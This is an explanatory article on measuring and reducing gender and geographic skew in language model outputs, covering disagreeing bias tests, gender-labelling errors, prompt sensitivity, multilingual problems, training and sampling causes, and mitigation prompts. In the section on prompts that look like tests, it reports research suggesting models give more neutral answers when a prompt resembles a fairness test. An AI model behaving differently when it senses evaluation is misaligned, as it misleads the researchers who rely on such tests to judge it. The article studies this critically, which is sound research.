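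Outside researchers have difficulty obtaining private conversations, and OpenAI did not release the ones it analysed. Two public collections, LMSYS and WildChat, contain real exchanges, but OpenAI took only the users' prompts from them. Studying the original answers would show what people received, including differences that matched prompts remove by design, which arise because women and men ask about different subjects or write in different styles.

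## Why the tests disagree

The tests of gender bias that researchers have compared do not all seem to measure the same thing. A model that does badly on one test does not usually do badly on the others, and rewording a prompt can change the result considerably. Errors in sampling and in identifying gender cause some of the disagreement, but a model's bias also depends on what the prompt asks it to do.

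### Prompts that look like tests

*Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao and Kreiss, 2025) tested whether models behave differently when a prompt resembles a bias test. It measured how likely each of six open models was to use "he", "she" or "they" after a prompt about a person with a feature such as long hair or a moustache. The prompts varied in whether they contained an instruction and whether they mentioned gender. For example, one prompt asked what word came to mind on hearing "long hair", and its counterpart asked what "gendered pronoun" came to mind.

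The total variation distance measures the change in pronouns on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (a complete change). For most models the average was about 0.5. A change of that size could be, for example, a shift in the shares of "he", "she" and "they" from 70%, 20% and 10% to 20%, 30% and 50%. Mentioning gender usually had a larger effect than adding an instruction, but mentioning gender had little effect on Llama 3.1 8B.

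Prompts that looked more like tests made "they" more likely and "he" less likely, while the effect on "she" varied between models. Gao and Kreiss suggest that models learned in training to give more neutral answers in contexts that resemble fairness tests. They point out that this doesn't require a model to be aware of the test.

Some of the shift may have a simpler cause, because the changes also altered the task. In the multiple-choice prompts that the paper prints, the version that asks for a pronoun includes "They" as an option, while the version that asks for a word has "She" instead. If the models received these exact lists, the options alone would have made "they" more common.

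Gao and Kreiss changed the prompts in two published tests and found that the wording affected the bias scores. In one test, P-AT, a model chooses between an answer about women and one about men. Adding "Gender Bias Test:" to the start of each prompt left the question and options unchanged, but on one set of questions it reduced the bias score of Flan-T5-xxl from 0.80 to 0.19. The score of the smaller Flan-T5-large went from 0.42 to −0.10, which reversed the direction of the bias. In the other test, telling models to infer the person's gender lowered all three bias scores for all four models. These models date from 2022 and 2023, so the effect could be larger or smaller in current ones.

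### Short tests and longer texts

A benchmark is more useful if its scores predict how models behave in ordinary tasks. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Language Models*, checked whether they do for gender and jobs. Their short test gave a model a phrase such as "accountant is" and recorded how probable male and female words were as the next word. They compared the results with three kinds of longer text about people in the same 40 jobs: bedtime stories, profiles of imaginary users of a product, and reading exercises for people learning English.

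The researchers calculated three scores for each task. Neutrality is the average gap between the male and female shares, regardless of direction. Skew is the average male share minus the female share. Stereotype is the average share that fits the usual gender for the job minus the share that doesn't. Suppose a model makes 90% of carpenters and 10% of nurses male. It scores 0.8 for neutrality, 0 for skew and 0.8 for stereotype. If it made 90% of both male, it would score 0.8 for both neutrality and skew, and 0 for stereotype. Two studies could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same texts by choosing different scores.

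The table shows the rank correlations between the short test and the longer texts.

| Longer text | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| User profiles | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English exercises | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

The correlations average 0.12, and none is statistically significant. The longer texts did not predict one another either, with average correlations between 0.04 and 0.18.

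These results make it risky to choose a model by its benchmark score. The 13B version of Llama 2 scored as the least biased of three sizes on the short test, but it ranked least biased in only three of the nine comparisons on longer texts, as often as a random choice would. Lum and colleagues note that Google and Anthropic have both presented a lower score on a bias benchmark as an improvement. But a lower score may not show that the model's stories are any less biased.

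However, the study can't rule out a useful relationship. GPT-4 and Mixtral did not provide the probabilities that the short test needs, so the correlations cover only seven Llama 2 and Flan-PaLM models. With seven models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.79 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one. The rankings have other weaknesses. Lum and colleagues treated the most negative skew as the least biased, so a model that wrote only about women would have come first. Chance raises the neutrality score of the longer texts. A perfectly balanced model would average about 0.14 with the 30 texts per job that most models wrote, and about 0.10 with the 64 that Flan-PaLM models wrote.

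Short tests still have an advantage when comparing many models. *Textual Entailment and Token Probability as Bias Evaluation Metrics* (2025) reports the common criticism that scores based on word probabilities are too far removed from real use, but adds that tests designed for one use are poorly suited to comparing many models. A short test might help a company narrow down a long list, but a company that wants a model for bedtime stories should then test the remaining candidates on bedtime stories.

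### Errors in identifying gender

Counting pronouns is simple, but it can assign a text the wrong gender. Lum and colleagues labelled a text male if more than half of its gendered pronouns were male, and female otherwise, including ties. A story about a girl who learns carpentry from her grandfather could therefore count as male if more of its pronouns refer to him than to her.

Inferring gender from names has different problems. *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* (Kalhor and Bahrak, 2025) used two commercial tools, Genderize.io and Namsor, to infer gender from names that models had suggested. The tools disagreed on 3.5% of the English names and 13.2% of the Persian ones. In *Who Gets Counted?* (2026), Genderize.io labelled 79% of 10,000 Chinese names, and 70% of those labels were correct. Telling it that the names were Chinese raised its accuracy to 74%, but it then labelled only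 half of the names. *The Legibility Gap* (2026) also found that such tools recognise far fewer Eastern names than Western ones. If a study drops the names a tool can't label, its figures for a worldwide cast of characters will mostly describe the Western characters.

More advanced software tries to link each pronoun to a character, which would help with the girl and her grandfather. But even a small error rate can matter when one gender is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 stories have a female animal, and the software is right 99% of the time whether or not the animal is female. It will find nearly all of the 20 but also mislabel about ten of the other 980, so about a third of the animals it labels female won't be female. The hand check of the animal stories showed the same problem.

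Some researchers use a second language model to judge the texts, but the result can depend on which model they use. *Beyond Single-Attribute Auditing* (2026) compared two judges, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, on whether adding a word such as "female" or "Black" to a prompt raised or lowered a bias score. Their results matched in 32 of 40 cases (80%), but about 65% would have matched by chance because both judges' results were mostly increases.

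Singular "they" is hard to interpret because it can refer to a non-binary person, leave a person's gender unspecified, or be used before the gender is given. Gao and Kreiss found that only 1.5% of answers beginning with "they" later specified a gender. This is probably an underestimate, because their search included words such as "woman" and "husband" but not "he", "she" or names. Mickel and colleagues' program counted "they" only when it appeared with a term such as "non-binary", so it would miss a non-binary character identified by pronoun alone.

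Studies often leave out texts without a clear gender. Suppose a program can't classify 20 of 100 biographies, and 60 of the other 80 are about women. A study that drops the 20 will report 75% women, but the true share could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. Discarding texts can also remove the most natural prompts. When Gao and Kreiss analysed the models' written answers, they excluded any combination of model and prompt type for which more than 60% of the answers contained no pronoun. Of the 18 combinations they excluded, 14 had prompts without an instruction, which looked least like tests. Muthukumarana and colleagues left a whole model, Llama 3.2 1B, out of some averages because they had so few usable bedtime stories from it.

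### A thousand answers to one prompt

A large sample can give a precise estimate that applies only to one prompt. Suppose a model writes 1,000 biographies from the same prompt, and 700 are about women. The standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, so the 95% interval for that prompt is 67% to 73%.

Suppose the researcher had instead collected 100 biographies from each of ten wordings, and the shares of women were 38%, 45%, 49%, 55%, 60%, 62%, 66%, 70%, 74% and 81%. The average is 60%, with a standard deviation of 13.5 points. If each wording counts as one observation, the standard error is 13.5 / √10, or about 4.3 points, and the 95% interval is roughly 50% to 70%. The total is still 1,000 biographies, but the interval is more than three times as wide, and the single-prompt interval doesn't include the average.

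For k wordings with n samples each, the standard error is approximately:

SE = √(τ² / k + p(1 − p) / (kn))

Here p is the average share and τ is the spread between wordings that would remain with unlimited samples, about 12.5 points in this example. More samples shrink only the second term. If a test used a single wording to estimate the average over wordings, the standard error would still be about 12.5 points after a million biographies.

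Moving the word "please" was enough to change GPT-5.1's usual country from Japan to Canada, and real prompts can vary at least this much. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) uses 54 versions of each test prompt to address this problem, combining three wordings each of the header, instructions and footer with two ways of ordering them. The question itself stays the same, so the 54 versions cover only part of the variation in how people write. Lum and colleagues tried ten wordings of each task with the Llama 2 models and found that scores varied significantly more on the short test than on each kind of longer text.

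Matched prompts don't avoid this problem, because changing a patient from "he" to "she" also changes the wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they paraphrased a sentence without changing the gender, the model changed its answer 14.1% of the time. They also reanalysed an earlier medical study that had reported effects of gender and writing style. With paraphrasing as the baseline, only 5 of 120 tests were significant, about as many as chance would produce at the usual 5% threshold.

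Gender may still have an effect. Random changes should go in both directions, whereas bias pushes answers one way. Using the same approach, Yang and colleagues found a clear bias in one direction when models guessed people's occupations from biographies. A study that measures the average difference between stories for sons and daughters is therefore less likely to mistake random changes for bias than one that only counts changed answers. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) observes that audits rarely report how many answers change when the prompt stays the same.

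The same paper points out that most audits reach company models through an online service that doesn't specify the version. The company can change the model without changing its name, so two studies of "GPT-4o" may have tested different versions. Lum and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by giving the full, dated name of the GPT-4 version they tested. With an open model, researchers can keep a copy and repeat the test later.

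### Gender in other languages

English tests often depend on "he" and "she", which makes them hard to translate. Finnish has a single word, "hän", for both. *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (2025) describes how pairs of test sentences about a man and a woman become identical in Finnish, so there is nothing left to compare. Researchers have replaced the pronouns with names or words such as "woman", or dropped the sentences.

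Languages with grammatical gender have the opposite problem, because other words in the sentence can reveal the answer. In *Gender Bias in Large Language Models across Multiple Languages*, Ding, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT to choose "he" or "she" for sentences about, for example, the most intelligent person someone had ever seen. They left French and Spanish out of this test because adjectives in those languages change with gender.

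In German, nouns for people usually carry gender too. "Lehrerin" is a female teacher, "Lehrkraft" is a neutral word for a teacher, and "Lehrer" can mean either a male teacher or a teacher of any gender. Readers tend to picture a man when they see the masculine form, even when the writer meant it generically. Counting pronouns would miss the gender in these nouns, so *Tackling the Generic Masculine* (Schmidt and Hess, 2026) presents a test, GenScore-DE, that covers nouns as well. Its 150 prompts describe 50 situations, each in masculine, feminine and neutral wording. A second language model classifies each answer as masculine, feminine, neutral or mixed.

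Only 12% of Mistral 7B's answers used neutral or inclusive forms. A model that always copied the gender of the prompt would have scored about 33%, because a third of the prompts are neutral. That share rose to 42% when the researchers told Mistral 7B to use neutral language. The second model gave the same classification 99% of the time in repeated tests, which shows only that it is consistent. Schmidt and Hess checked the results by hand for plausibility but did not report how often people agreed with the results.

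Grammar can also influence whom a model writes about. German has no grammatically neutral way to say "a person", since "die Person" is feminine and "der Mensch" is masculine. In *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), eight models were given German prompts without stereotypes; four wrote mostly about women and four mostly about men. But in three of the eight, including GPT-4o, the character's gender matched the prompt's grammatical gender about 80% of the time. The masculine forms in the Hindi script prompt may have had a similar effect.

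Comparisons between languages are especially difficult. Biesialska, Solans and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship of Social Gender Equality and Grammatical Gender*, tested older models trained for English, German, Spanish or Polish. They used an association score:

association = log(p(word with the context) / p(word without the context))

One test compares the probability a model gives "she" in the sentence "She works in the construction sector" with the probability it gives "she" when "construction" is hidden. This works poorly with job titles in gendered languages. In Spanish, "enfermera" already means a female nurse, so the score partly measures grammar. Biesialska and colleagues therefore replaced jobs with sectors of the economy, whose names don't change with the worker's gender.

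The Polish models showed the least stereotyping on average. The researchers suggest that Polish grammar affects how models learn about gender, but it may instead have made stereotypes harder for the test to detect. Polish past-tense and conditional verbs agree with the subject's gender, and three of the five test sentences contain such verbs. If the verb makes "she" 96% likely without the word "construction" and 95% likely with it, the score is about −0.01. In English, where nothing else in the sentence reveals the gender, a fall from 30% to 10% would give −1.1. A low score in Polish could therefore reflect the gender marked on the verb rather than a lack of stereotyping.

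Persian has no gendered pronouns, so Kalhor and Bahrak asked four models to name a person with a certain job, field of study, favorite color or sport. They ran 96 prompts 100 times in Persian and in English. They conclude that gender disparities were greater in Persian, but their index of bias was higher in English for every model except Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Both findings could be correct, because the index ignores direction, like Lum and colleagues' neutrality score. Suppose women make up 20% of the names for every field of study in Persian, while in English they make up none of the names for half the fields and all of them for the rest. Persian has far fewer women overall but a lower index, 0.6 compared with 1 for English. The two cases also differed in more than language, since the models had to give Persian names in one and English names in the other.

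### Sensitivity as a fact about use

Two tests can disagree without either being wrong. If models produce different proportions of women when asked for "a biography of an engineer" and "a story about an engineer", both results accurately describe what people receive. On this view, a model has no single true level of bias, and its sensitivity to wording is part of its behaviour.

This argument is good when the prompts resemble real requests, but weaker when they begin with a label such as "Gender Bias Test:", which few users would type. It is also a reason for researchers to use prompts written by real users and to report how much the results vary. Lum and colleagues recommend taking prompts from public collections of conversations such as WildChat. They acknowledge that their own prompts, which they based on common uses described in the media, lack the variety of real ones.

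### What a study should report

The details that readers need in order to compare results take only a few lines to state.

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Model | The exact version, including any date in its name |
| Date | When the model wrote the texts, which may be long before publication |
| Settings | The temperature, length limit, system prompt and any tools, such as web search |
| Prompts | Every wording and language, and how the researchers chose them |
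| Baseline | The distribution for comparison, its source and the reason for choosing it |
| Denominator | The number of texts without a clear gender or place, and whether the percentages include them |
| Interval | The margin of error, and whether it covers other wordings or only repeated samples |

For the invented biographies, a report would need more detail than "60% of the engineers were women." It would also give the model's version and settings, the test date, and the sample size (1,000 biographies, 100 from each of ten listed wordings, all with a clear gender). It would include the 95% interval across wordings (50% to 70%) and the share of women in the workforce used as the baseline (20%).

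## How training and sampling produce the skew

A model's lean towards a gender or a place can start in the text it learns from, grow during post-training, and grow again when the software picks each word. The evidence is strongest for countries, because researchers can count country names in training text and compare the counts with a model's answers. For gender, the counts often lean towards one gender and the model's answers towards the other.

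### What the training text contains

Some countries appear far more often in training text than others. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counts country names in the text used to train OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3. China appears 441 million times, France 211.5 million, Brazil 67.3 million and Luxembourg 6.8 million. Brazil has about three times as many people as France but less than a third of the mentions. Luxembourg has about ten mentions per resident, while China has about one for every three residents.

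Many companies don't publish their training text, so Decoupes, Interdonato and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of geographical distortions in language models*, studied it indirectly by checking models' vocabularies for the names of 4,916 cities with more than 100,000 people. A vocabulary is a model's fixed list of tokens, and the words that have whole tokens are mostly those that were common in training. BERT, an early Google model, has whole tokens for London and Paris but not for Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso. The measure is rough because some city names, such as Nice and Reading, are also ordinary English words.

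Rare names also tend to take more tokens. In *Richer Countries and Richer Representations* (2022), the frequency of a country's name in training text explained 38% of the variation in how many tokens BERT split it into. Names with several tokens tend to get lower probabilities, so a country's name may get a lower probability both because it is rare and because it is split into more tokens.

Most gender counts use pronouns. In *BeanCounter* (2024), a collection of company filings, 48.5% of the documents with "he", "she", "they" or a related form contained a male pronoun, and 29.8% contained a female one. Filings often describe executives, so the gap may differ in ordinary web text. This method, which *ROBBIE* also used, counts each document at most once per gender, so a document with a hundred uses of "he" and one of "she" adds one to both totals.

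The study AIhub described, on sentences without gendered language, looked at which words appear near each pronoun in the Pile. It found that the typical word was only slightly more associated with "he" than with "she". The study's score adjusts for how common each pronoun is, so it doesn't show whether the Pile mentions more men than women.

Women are the subjects of only about a fifth of the biographies on English Wikipedia. If a model copied this proportion, about one in five of the biographies it wrote would be about a woman.

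Training text also links names to pronouns. *MISGENDERED* (2023) found that models were 2.7 times as accurate with masculine pronouns for people with male names as for people with female names. The researchers suggest that the models had memorized which pronouns usually go with which names. If so, a model that keeps choosing the same few names will also keep choosing the same pronouns.

### From mentions to answers

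Schwöbel and colleagues tested whether a model's country probabilities follow its training text. They measured erasure with a score that covers only countries whose share in the baseline (p) is more than three times their share in the output (q):

erasure = Σ p ln(p / q)

A country with 10% of the world's English speakers and 2% of the model's probability would add 0.1 × ln 5, or about 0.16, to the score. GPT-NeoX, an open model from 2022, and the country mentions in its training text, the Pile, both scored 0.46 when the baseline was the number of English speakers. The model's score fell to 0.08 when the researchers used the Pile as the baseline, so its probabilities were much closer to the text than to the distribution of English speakers.

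The researchers acknowledge that this is a correlation, since they didn't retrain the model on different text, but other research supports the link. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that models were more likely to recall facts that appeared more often in their training text. The pattern emerged early in training and strengthened over time.

Chan and colleagues changed the training text. They trained small models from scratch and asked questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. Early in training, the models tended to choose the country they had seen more often, in this case France, which is wrong. Later they tended to choose the country named first or last in the question. With enough examples of the task, they learned to choose the larger country.

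When the researchers selected training text that mentioned countries about equally often, the early preference for common names became much weaker. This is the best evidence that differences in how often names are mentioned cause a skew, but it comes from models with only 163 million parameters, the numbers that a model learns. Selecting text by country also changed its subject matter, for example by removing articles about American politics.

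The researchers found a similar sequence in the largest OLMo 2 model, which has 32 billion parameters. At the earliest point they could examine, frequency was the best predictor of its answers in 15 of 18 tasks, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller or lower value, where the more common name is usually wrong. Training can correct this tendency when a question has a right answer. The tendency might last longer for questions without one, such as which country has smarter people, but the experiment didn't include any.

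### How sampling sharpens a skew

If a model has two options and gives one a probability of p at a temperature of 1, that option's share at temperature T is:

share = p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

If a model gives two options probabilities of 60% and 40%, sampling at a temperature of 0.5 raises the larger probability to 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.36 / 0.52, or about 69%. That probability approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero.

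| Larger share at T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 55% | 69% | 98% |
| 95% | 81% | 99.7% | almost 100% |

For a single choice, temperature can't reverse a preference or create one where the options are equally likely.

Other sampling settings can remove an option entirely. With top-p sampling at 0.9, the software keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 90%, then discards the rest. If "he" has a probability of 92% and "she" has 8%, "she" will never be chosen at that point. Schwöbel and colleagues point out that settings like this can make rarely mentioned countries appear even less often than the model's probabilities suggest.

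Sampling doesn't seem to explain the shortage of female animals in stories, because changing the temperature barely affected the results. Gemini 2.5 Flash made 63% of its animals masculine. If it had made the same 63/37 choice in every story, halving the temperature would have raised that share to about 74%. Temperature probably mattered so little because the earlier words in a story usually settle the pronoun. If "he" is almost certain in some stories and "it" is almost certain in others, a moderate change in temperature will have little effect on either.

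This suggests that the skew was already in the probabilities the models had learned. But the temperature setting may have had no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, as seemed to be the case for Claude and newer GPT models in Parikh's test.

### Why rewarding good answers can narrow them

Post-training often uses people's choices between pairs of answers. A reward model learns to predict those choices by scoring answers, and training then makes the language model more likely to give high-scoring answers. A penalty keeps the language model from moving too far from its earlier version. If many answers are equally good, even a small bias in the scores can decide which one the language model gives most often.

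Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human raters have such a bias because people tend to like familiar, predictable text. The researchers treat a rater's score as the answer's real usefulness plus α times the logarithm of its probability before post-training. If α is above zero, raters favor more typical answers. Training on those scores then gives:

new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ × exp(usefulness / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

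Here β is the strength of the penalty. When two answers are equally useful, the second factor cancels and only the power γ matters. If γ is 2, a 60/40 split becomes 69/31, the same as if the temperature were halved. Sampling the new model at a temperature of 0.5 would widen the split further, to about 84/16.

To test for the bias, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers that human raters had judged equally correct. The raters still tended to find the more probable answer more helpful, with an estimated α of 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which model supplied the probabilities. But equally correct answers can differ in other ways, and clear writing may be both more probable and more helpful. The researchers also measured probability per token, but the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so these estimates don't show how much sharpening to expect.

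*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* instead attributes the skew to the penalty, which it says makes models give too much weight to majority opinions. The raters and the penalty could both contribute, since γ depends on both.

### The same model before and after post-training

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4o answered 42 in 78% of cases when asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100. When told not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52% of cases.

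To find out whether post-training was responsible for the skew, researchers asked open models to choose between options with stated probabilities, such as a fair coin flip. They used total variation distance to measure how far the frequencies of the answers were from those probabilities. For OLMo 2, the average distance was 0.24 before post-training, 0.32 after training on example answers, 0.41 after training on preferences and 0.44 after a final stage that rewarded answers a program could check.

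To check whether any additional training would have this effect, the researchers also compared versions of Qwen 2.5. Extra training on ordinary text and code left the distance about the same (0.17, compared with 0.20 for the original), while post-training raised it to 0.54. In another test, they applied varying amounts of the change that post-training makes to a model, and the answers were further from the target when they applied more of it. These results are good evidence that post-training narrows choices, although none of the choices tested involved gender or place.

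The skew can be too strong to undo by raising the temperature. In some of the tests on GPT-4o, the scores of the two most likely tokens differed by 14, which makes the first about 1.2 million times as likely as the second. At a temperature of 2, the highest that OpenAI allows, the first would still be about 1,100 times as likely. A 70/30 split between them would require a temperature of about 17.

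The stage at which a model's answers become less varied depends on the training examples. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed OLMo 3 7B through different kinds of post-training. They measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks. The table gives the changes as percentages of the original model's diversity.

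| Version | Example answers | Preferences | Final rewards | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Rewards only | no such stage | no such stage | −7 | 93% |

The Think version learned from reasoning written by only two other models, while the Instruct version learned from more varied examples. The versions trained only with rewards, on tasks such as mathematics and coding, kept most of their diversity. Training with rewards therefore doesn't always narrow a model's answers much, at least when the rewards don't depend on human preferences.

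A model's writing can also improve in quality as it narrows. The finished Think and Instruct models lost about 63% of their diversity in creative writing, but GPT-4.1 mini, used as a judge, rated their stories above the original model's more than 97% of the time. Narrowing is not inevitable, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models give answers more varied than they should be.

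A few thousand examples may be enough to give a model a default character or setting. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Hamilton and Mimno traced the habit of writing about someone called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. This evidence is unusually direct, and they could get it only because outsiders could read the data.

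If post-training only sharpened a model's existing preferences, female-dominated jobs would become more female in its output and male-dominated jobs more male. In the OccuGender tests, female-dominated jobs consistently became more female, but male-dominated jobs often became less male. OLMo 3's stories about workers also gained female characters at every stage. Something besides sharpening, such as the example answers or the raters' preferences, seems to have moved these models towards women.

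### Artificial Hivemind

Different models can also converge on the same answers. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected 26,070 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot, about 58% of which asked for creative content. It tested more than 70 models on 100 of these requests and reported detailed results for 25 models, each of which answered every request 50 times.

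The researchers scored how similar the answers were in meaning. Pairs of answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average score was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models to the same request had average scores of 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, the 25 models mostly described it as a river or a weaver.

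Raising the temperature to 2, with a setting that removed very unlikely tokens, reduced the repetition only somewhat. About 61% of pairs from the same model still scored above 0.8 for similarity. The scores don't show how much of this repetition is excessive. Answers to the same request should be more alike than answers to unrelated ones, and the study didn't collect answers from people, who might also compare time to a river.

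The study also suggests that reward models could contribute to the repetition. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of many answers and found that reward models' scores matched the ratings less well when the answers were of similar quality. A reward model may therefore score one answer above others that people like equally. The researchers do not determine what causes the repetition, but they suggest that companies may share sources of data or train on text written by other models.

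### Do models only mirror their data?

A common explanation for all these skews is that models repeat the proportions in their training text. GPT-NeoX nearly did so for countries, but it had no post-training, and the test used its probabilities instead of sampled answers.

Models that have finished training often give one answer far more frequently than its share of the real world or the training text would plausibly justify. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Claude 4 Sonnet named California in 95 of 100 answers when asked for a US state, though California has only about 12% of the country's people. Training text may explain why California was the most common answer, but sharpening, which makes likely answers even more likely, better explains why it reached 95%.

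The default countries differ between OpenAI's own models and can change when the word "please" moves within the prompt. Janowicz and colleagues argue that how often countries appear in training text doesn't readily explain either result.

A defender of the mirror theory could reply that the overall number of mentions is the wrong comparison, because a model predicts what follows particular words. "Name a country, please" might resemble quizzes in which Japan is a common answer, while "Please name a country" might resemble other text. OpenAI's models may also have learned from different text. The low temperature probably made GPT-5.1's switch from Japan to Canada look larger than the underlying change in probabilities.

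The biographies are stronger evidence that models don't simply mirror their training text. Male pronouns appear in more documents than female ones, and most Wikipedia biographies are about men, yet recent models write mostly about women. Post-training can't be the whole explanation, because OLMo 3 already over-represented women relative to the US workforce before that stage. Other parts of the training text may describe more women at work than these counts suggest, or the model may not have learned the proportions accurately.

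The cause remains unproved for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini because their developers don't publish the full training text, the example answers or the raters' choices. The facts that companies do release are often too general to help. For instance, Decoupes and colleagues report that about 90% of Llama 2's training text was in English, but that figure doesn't show how many of the engineers mentioned in the text were women. A company might have told raters to favor female characters, the raters might have preferred them without being told to, or the example answers might have come from another model that already wrote mostly about women. Any of these could produce the same biographies, so outsiders can't identify the cause from the output alone.

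## Attempts to reduce the skew

A company can reduce a skew without knowing its cause, but it has to decide what the output should look like. It could aim for equal shares, match real-world shares, leave gender or location unspecified, or ask users what they want. Bringing the output closer to one of these goals can move it further from another.

Suppose 65 of a model's 100 biographies of engineers are about women, and women make up 20% of the engineering workforce. Equal shares would require 15 fewer biographies of women, and matching the workforce would require 45 fewer. Instructing the model to include more women, which might have helped an older model, would move it further from both targets.

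Dimgba, Oba and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations*, argue for giving every group an equal share in stories about people at work. They want each group to have the same chance of appearing, and they think this counteracts past bias by making overlooked groups visible. Matching real-world shares makes more sense when people use the output as information, for example when a researcher generates profiles to stand in for actual workers.

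Gender-neutral wording suits a summary of an email whose writer never stated a gender, but in fiction it can leave readers with few heroines. Asking the user works well when the answer depends on where they live, as with an emergency number. A similar question before a bedtime story may only be a nuisance. When a program sends requests automatically, nobody is there to answer.

### Telling the model to be fair

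The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* tested this on 109 historical events, each with a neutral description and two countries' views of what happened. Four models had to choose the correct view, or answer that both or neither were right. The researchers then repeated the questions with an added instruction to be unbiased and avoid stereotypes.

For the 14 events that involved the United States and China, each model gave 42 answers with the line and 42 without it. GPT-4o-mini chose the American view 34 times without the line and 35 times with it. For GigaChat-Max, a Russian model, the number fell from 30 to 28. With the line, Llama 4 Maverick called the two views equally correct 22 times, up from 18, and Qwen 2.5 did so 14 times, down from 16. Chance could explain all these changes.

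The models did respond to an instruction that specified a perspective. When the prompt told GPT-4o-mini to answer as a Chinese patriot, it chose the American view in only 2 of 42 answers. The line about bias may have failed because it didn't say what an unbiased answer would be. One country's account of a dispute can be more accurate than the other's, so choosing it isn't always biased. The experiment tested judgments about history, not which country a model names when the prompt doesn't specify a place.

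*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether asking models to explain their reasoning, or adding a statement encouraging diversity, would reduce differences in how they treated male and female job candidates. Neither did so consistently. Both worked best on pay, where the models had favored men.

An instruction can also narrow the gap between groups while making the decisions worse. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' decisions about people with the same models' decisions when the prompt left out gender and race. Telling the models not to discriminate mostly reduced the bias, but it moved their answers further from those they gave without that information and often changed their rate of "yes" answers.

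Suppose a model approves 60% of men's applications, 50% of women's, and 55% when it has no information about gender. If an instruction leads it to approve 80% of both, the gap disappears, but both rates are further from 55%. Deleting the gender from the prompt would be a better remedy. This isn't possible for an open request for a biography, because the prompt contains no gender to delete.

Other instructions overcorrect the skew. In *Gender Bias in Instruction-Guided Speech Synthesis Models* (2025), researchers added phrases such as "paying attention to diversity" to requests for speech in the style of a particular occupation. The phrases reduced the skew in some cases, increased it in others, and sometimes turned a male skew into a female one. The request for worldwide names had a similar effect in text, making "Amara" Sonnet 4.5's standard name for a woman.

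### Feeding a model its own explanation

Dimgba and colleagues tried a more elaborate prompt on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4 Turbo. For each of 25 occupational groups, they asked each model to write 24 stories about professionals in one answer and to give every professional a gender and an ethnicity. They then showed the model the distribution of its characters and asked for an explanation. They put that explanation into a new request for 24 stories with an "equal and balanced" mix. For comparison, they also requested an equal and balanced mix without including an explanation.

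The table shows how many of the 25 groups had exactly 12 women and 12 men.

| Model | Original request | Request for balance | Balance and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 16 | 21 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 8 | 21 | 17 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 10 | 11 | 8 |

Adding the explanation improved the gender balance only for Claude, and the rise from 16 to 21 could be due to chance because there was only one batch of stories per group. For Llama, a plain request for balance greatly improved the balance. GPT-4 Turbo did slightly worse with the explanation than without it, and all 17 of its uneven batches had more women than men.

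There was also little gender bias to remove. Women made up 51.5% of each model's characters under the original request. If a coin toss had decided each character's gender, only about four of the 25 batches (16%) would have split exactly 12 to 12. The models produced eight to eleven such batches, so they seem to balance the characters within a batch, which is impossible when each request produces a single story.

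Asking for many stories at once may by itself reduce the skew. Llama 3.1 70B wrote mostly about women when Mickel and colleagues requested one biography at a time, although their prompts also differed in other ways. However, stories in a batch of 24 were typically one to three sentences long, while a story requested alone often exceeded 800 words.

The results for ethnicity were better. With the final prompt, all three models came significantly closer to equal shares for combinations of ethnicity and gender than they did with the plain request for balance. But the final prompt also asked for balanced genders "within each ethnicity", which the plain request did not. That wording may have produced the improvement even without the explanation.

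Balancing one trait can make another less balanced. *Understanding and evaluating computer vision models through the lens of counterfactuals* (2025), which studied image generators, found that making pictures of athletes more ethnically diverse made them less diverse in gender. Correcting a geographic skew in a model's stories could likewise change the proportion of women in them, so a test should measure both geography and gender.

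### Drawing the detail by lot

A more dependable method is to have a program draw a gender or a city at random from a list and add it to the prompt before the model starts writing. If "woman" and "man" have equal weights, about half of the biographies will be about women, whatever the model would have chosen. The weights could instead follow labour statistics, and the list could include non-binary people.

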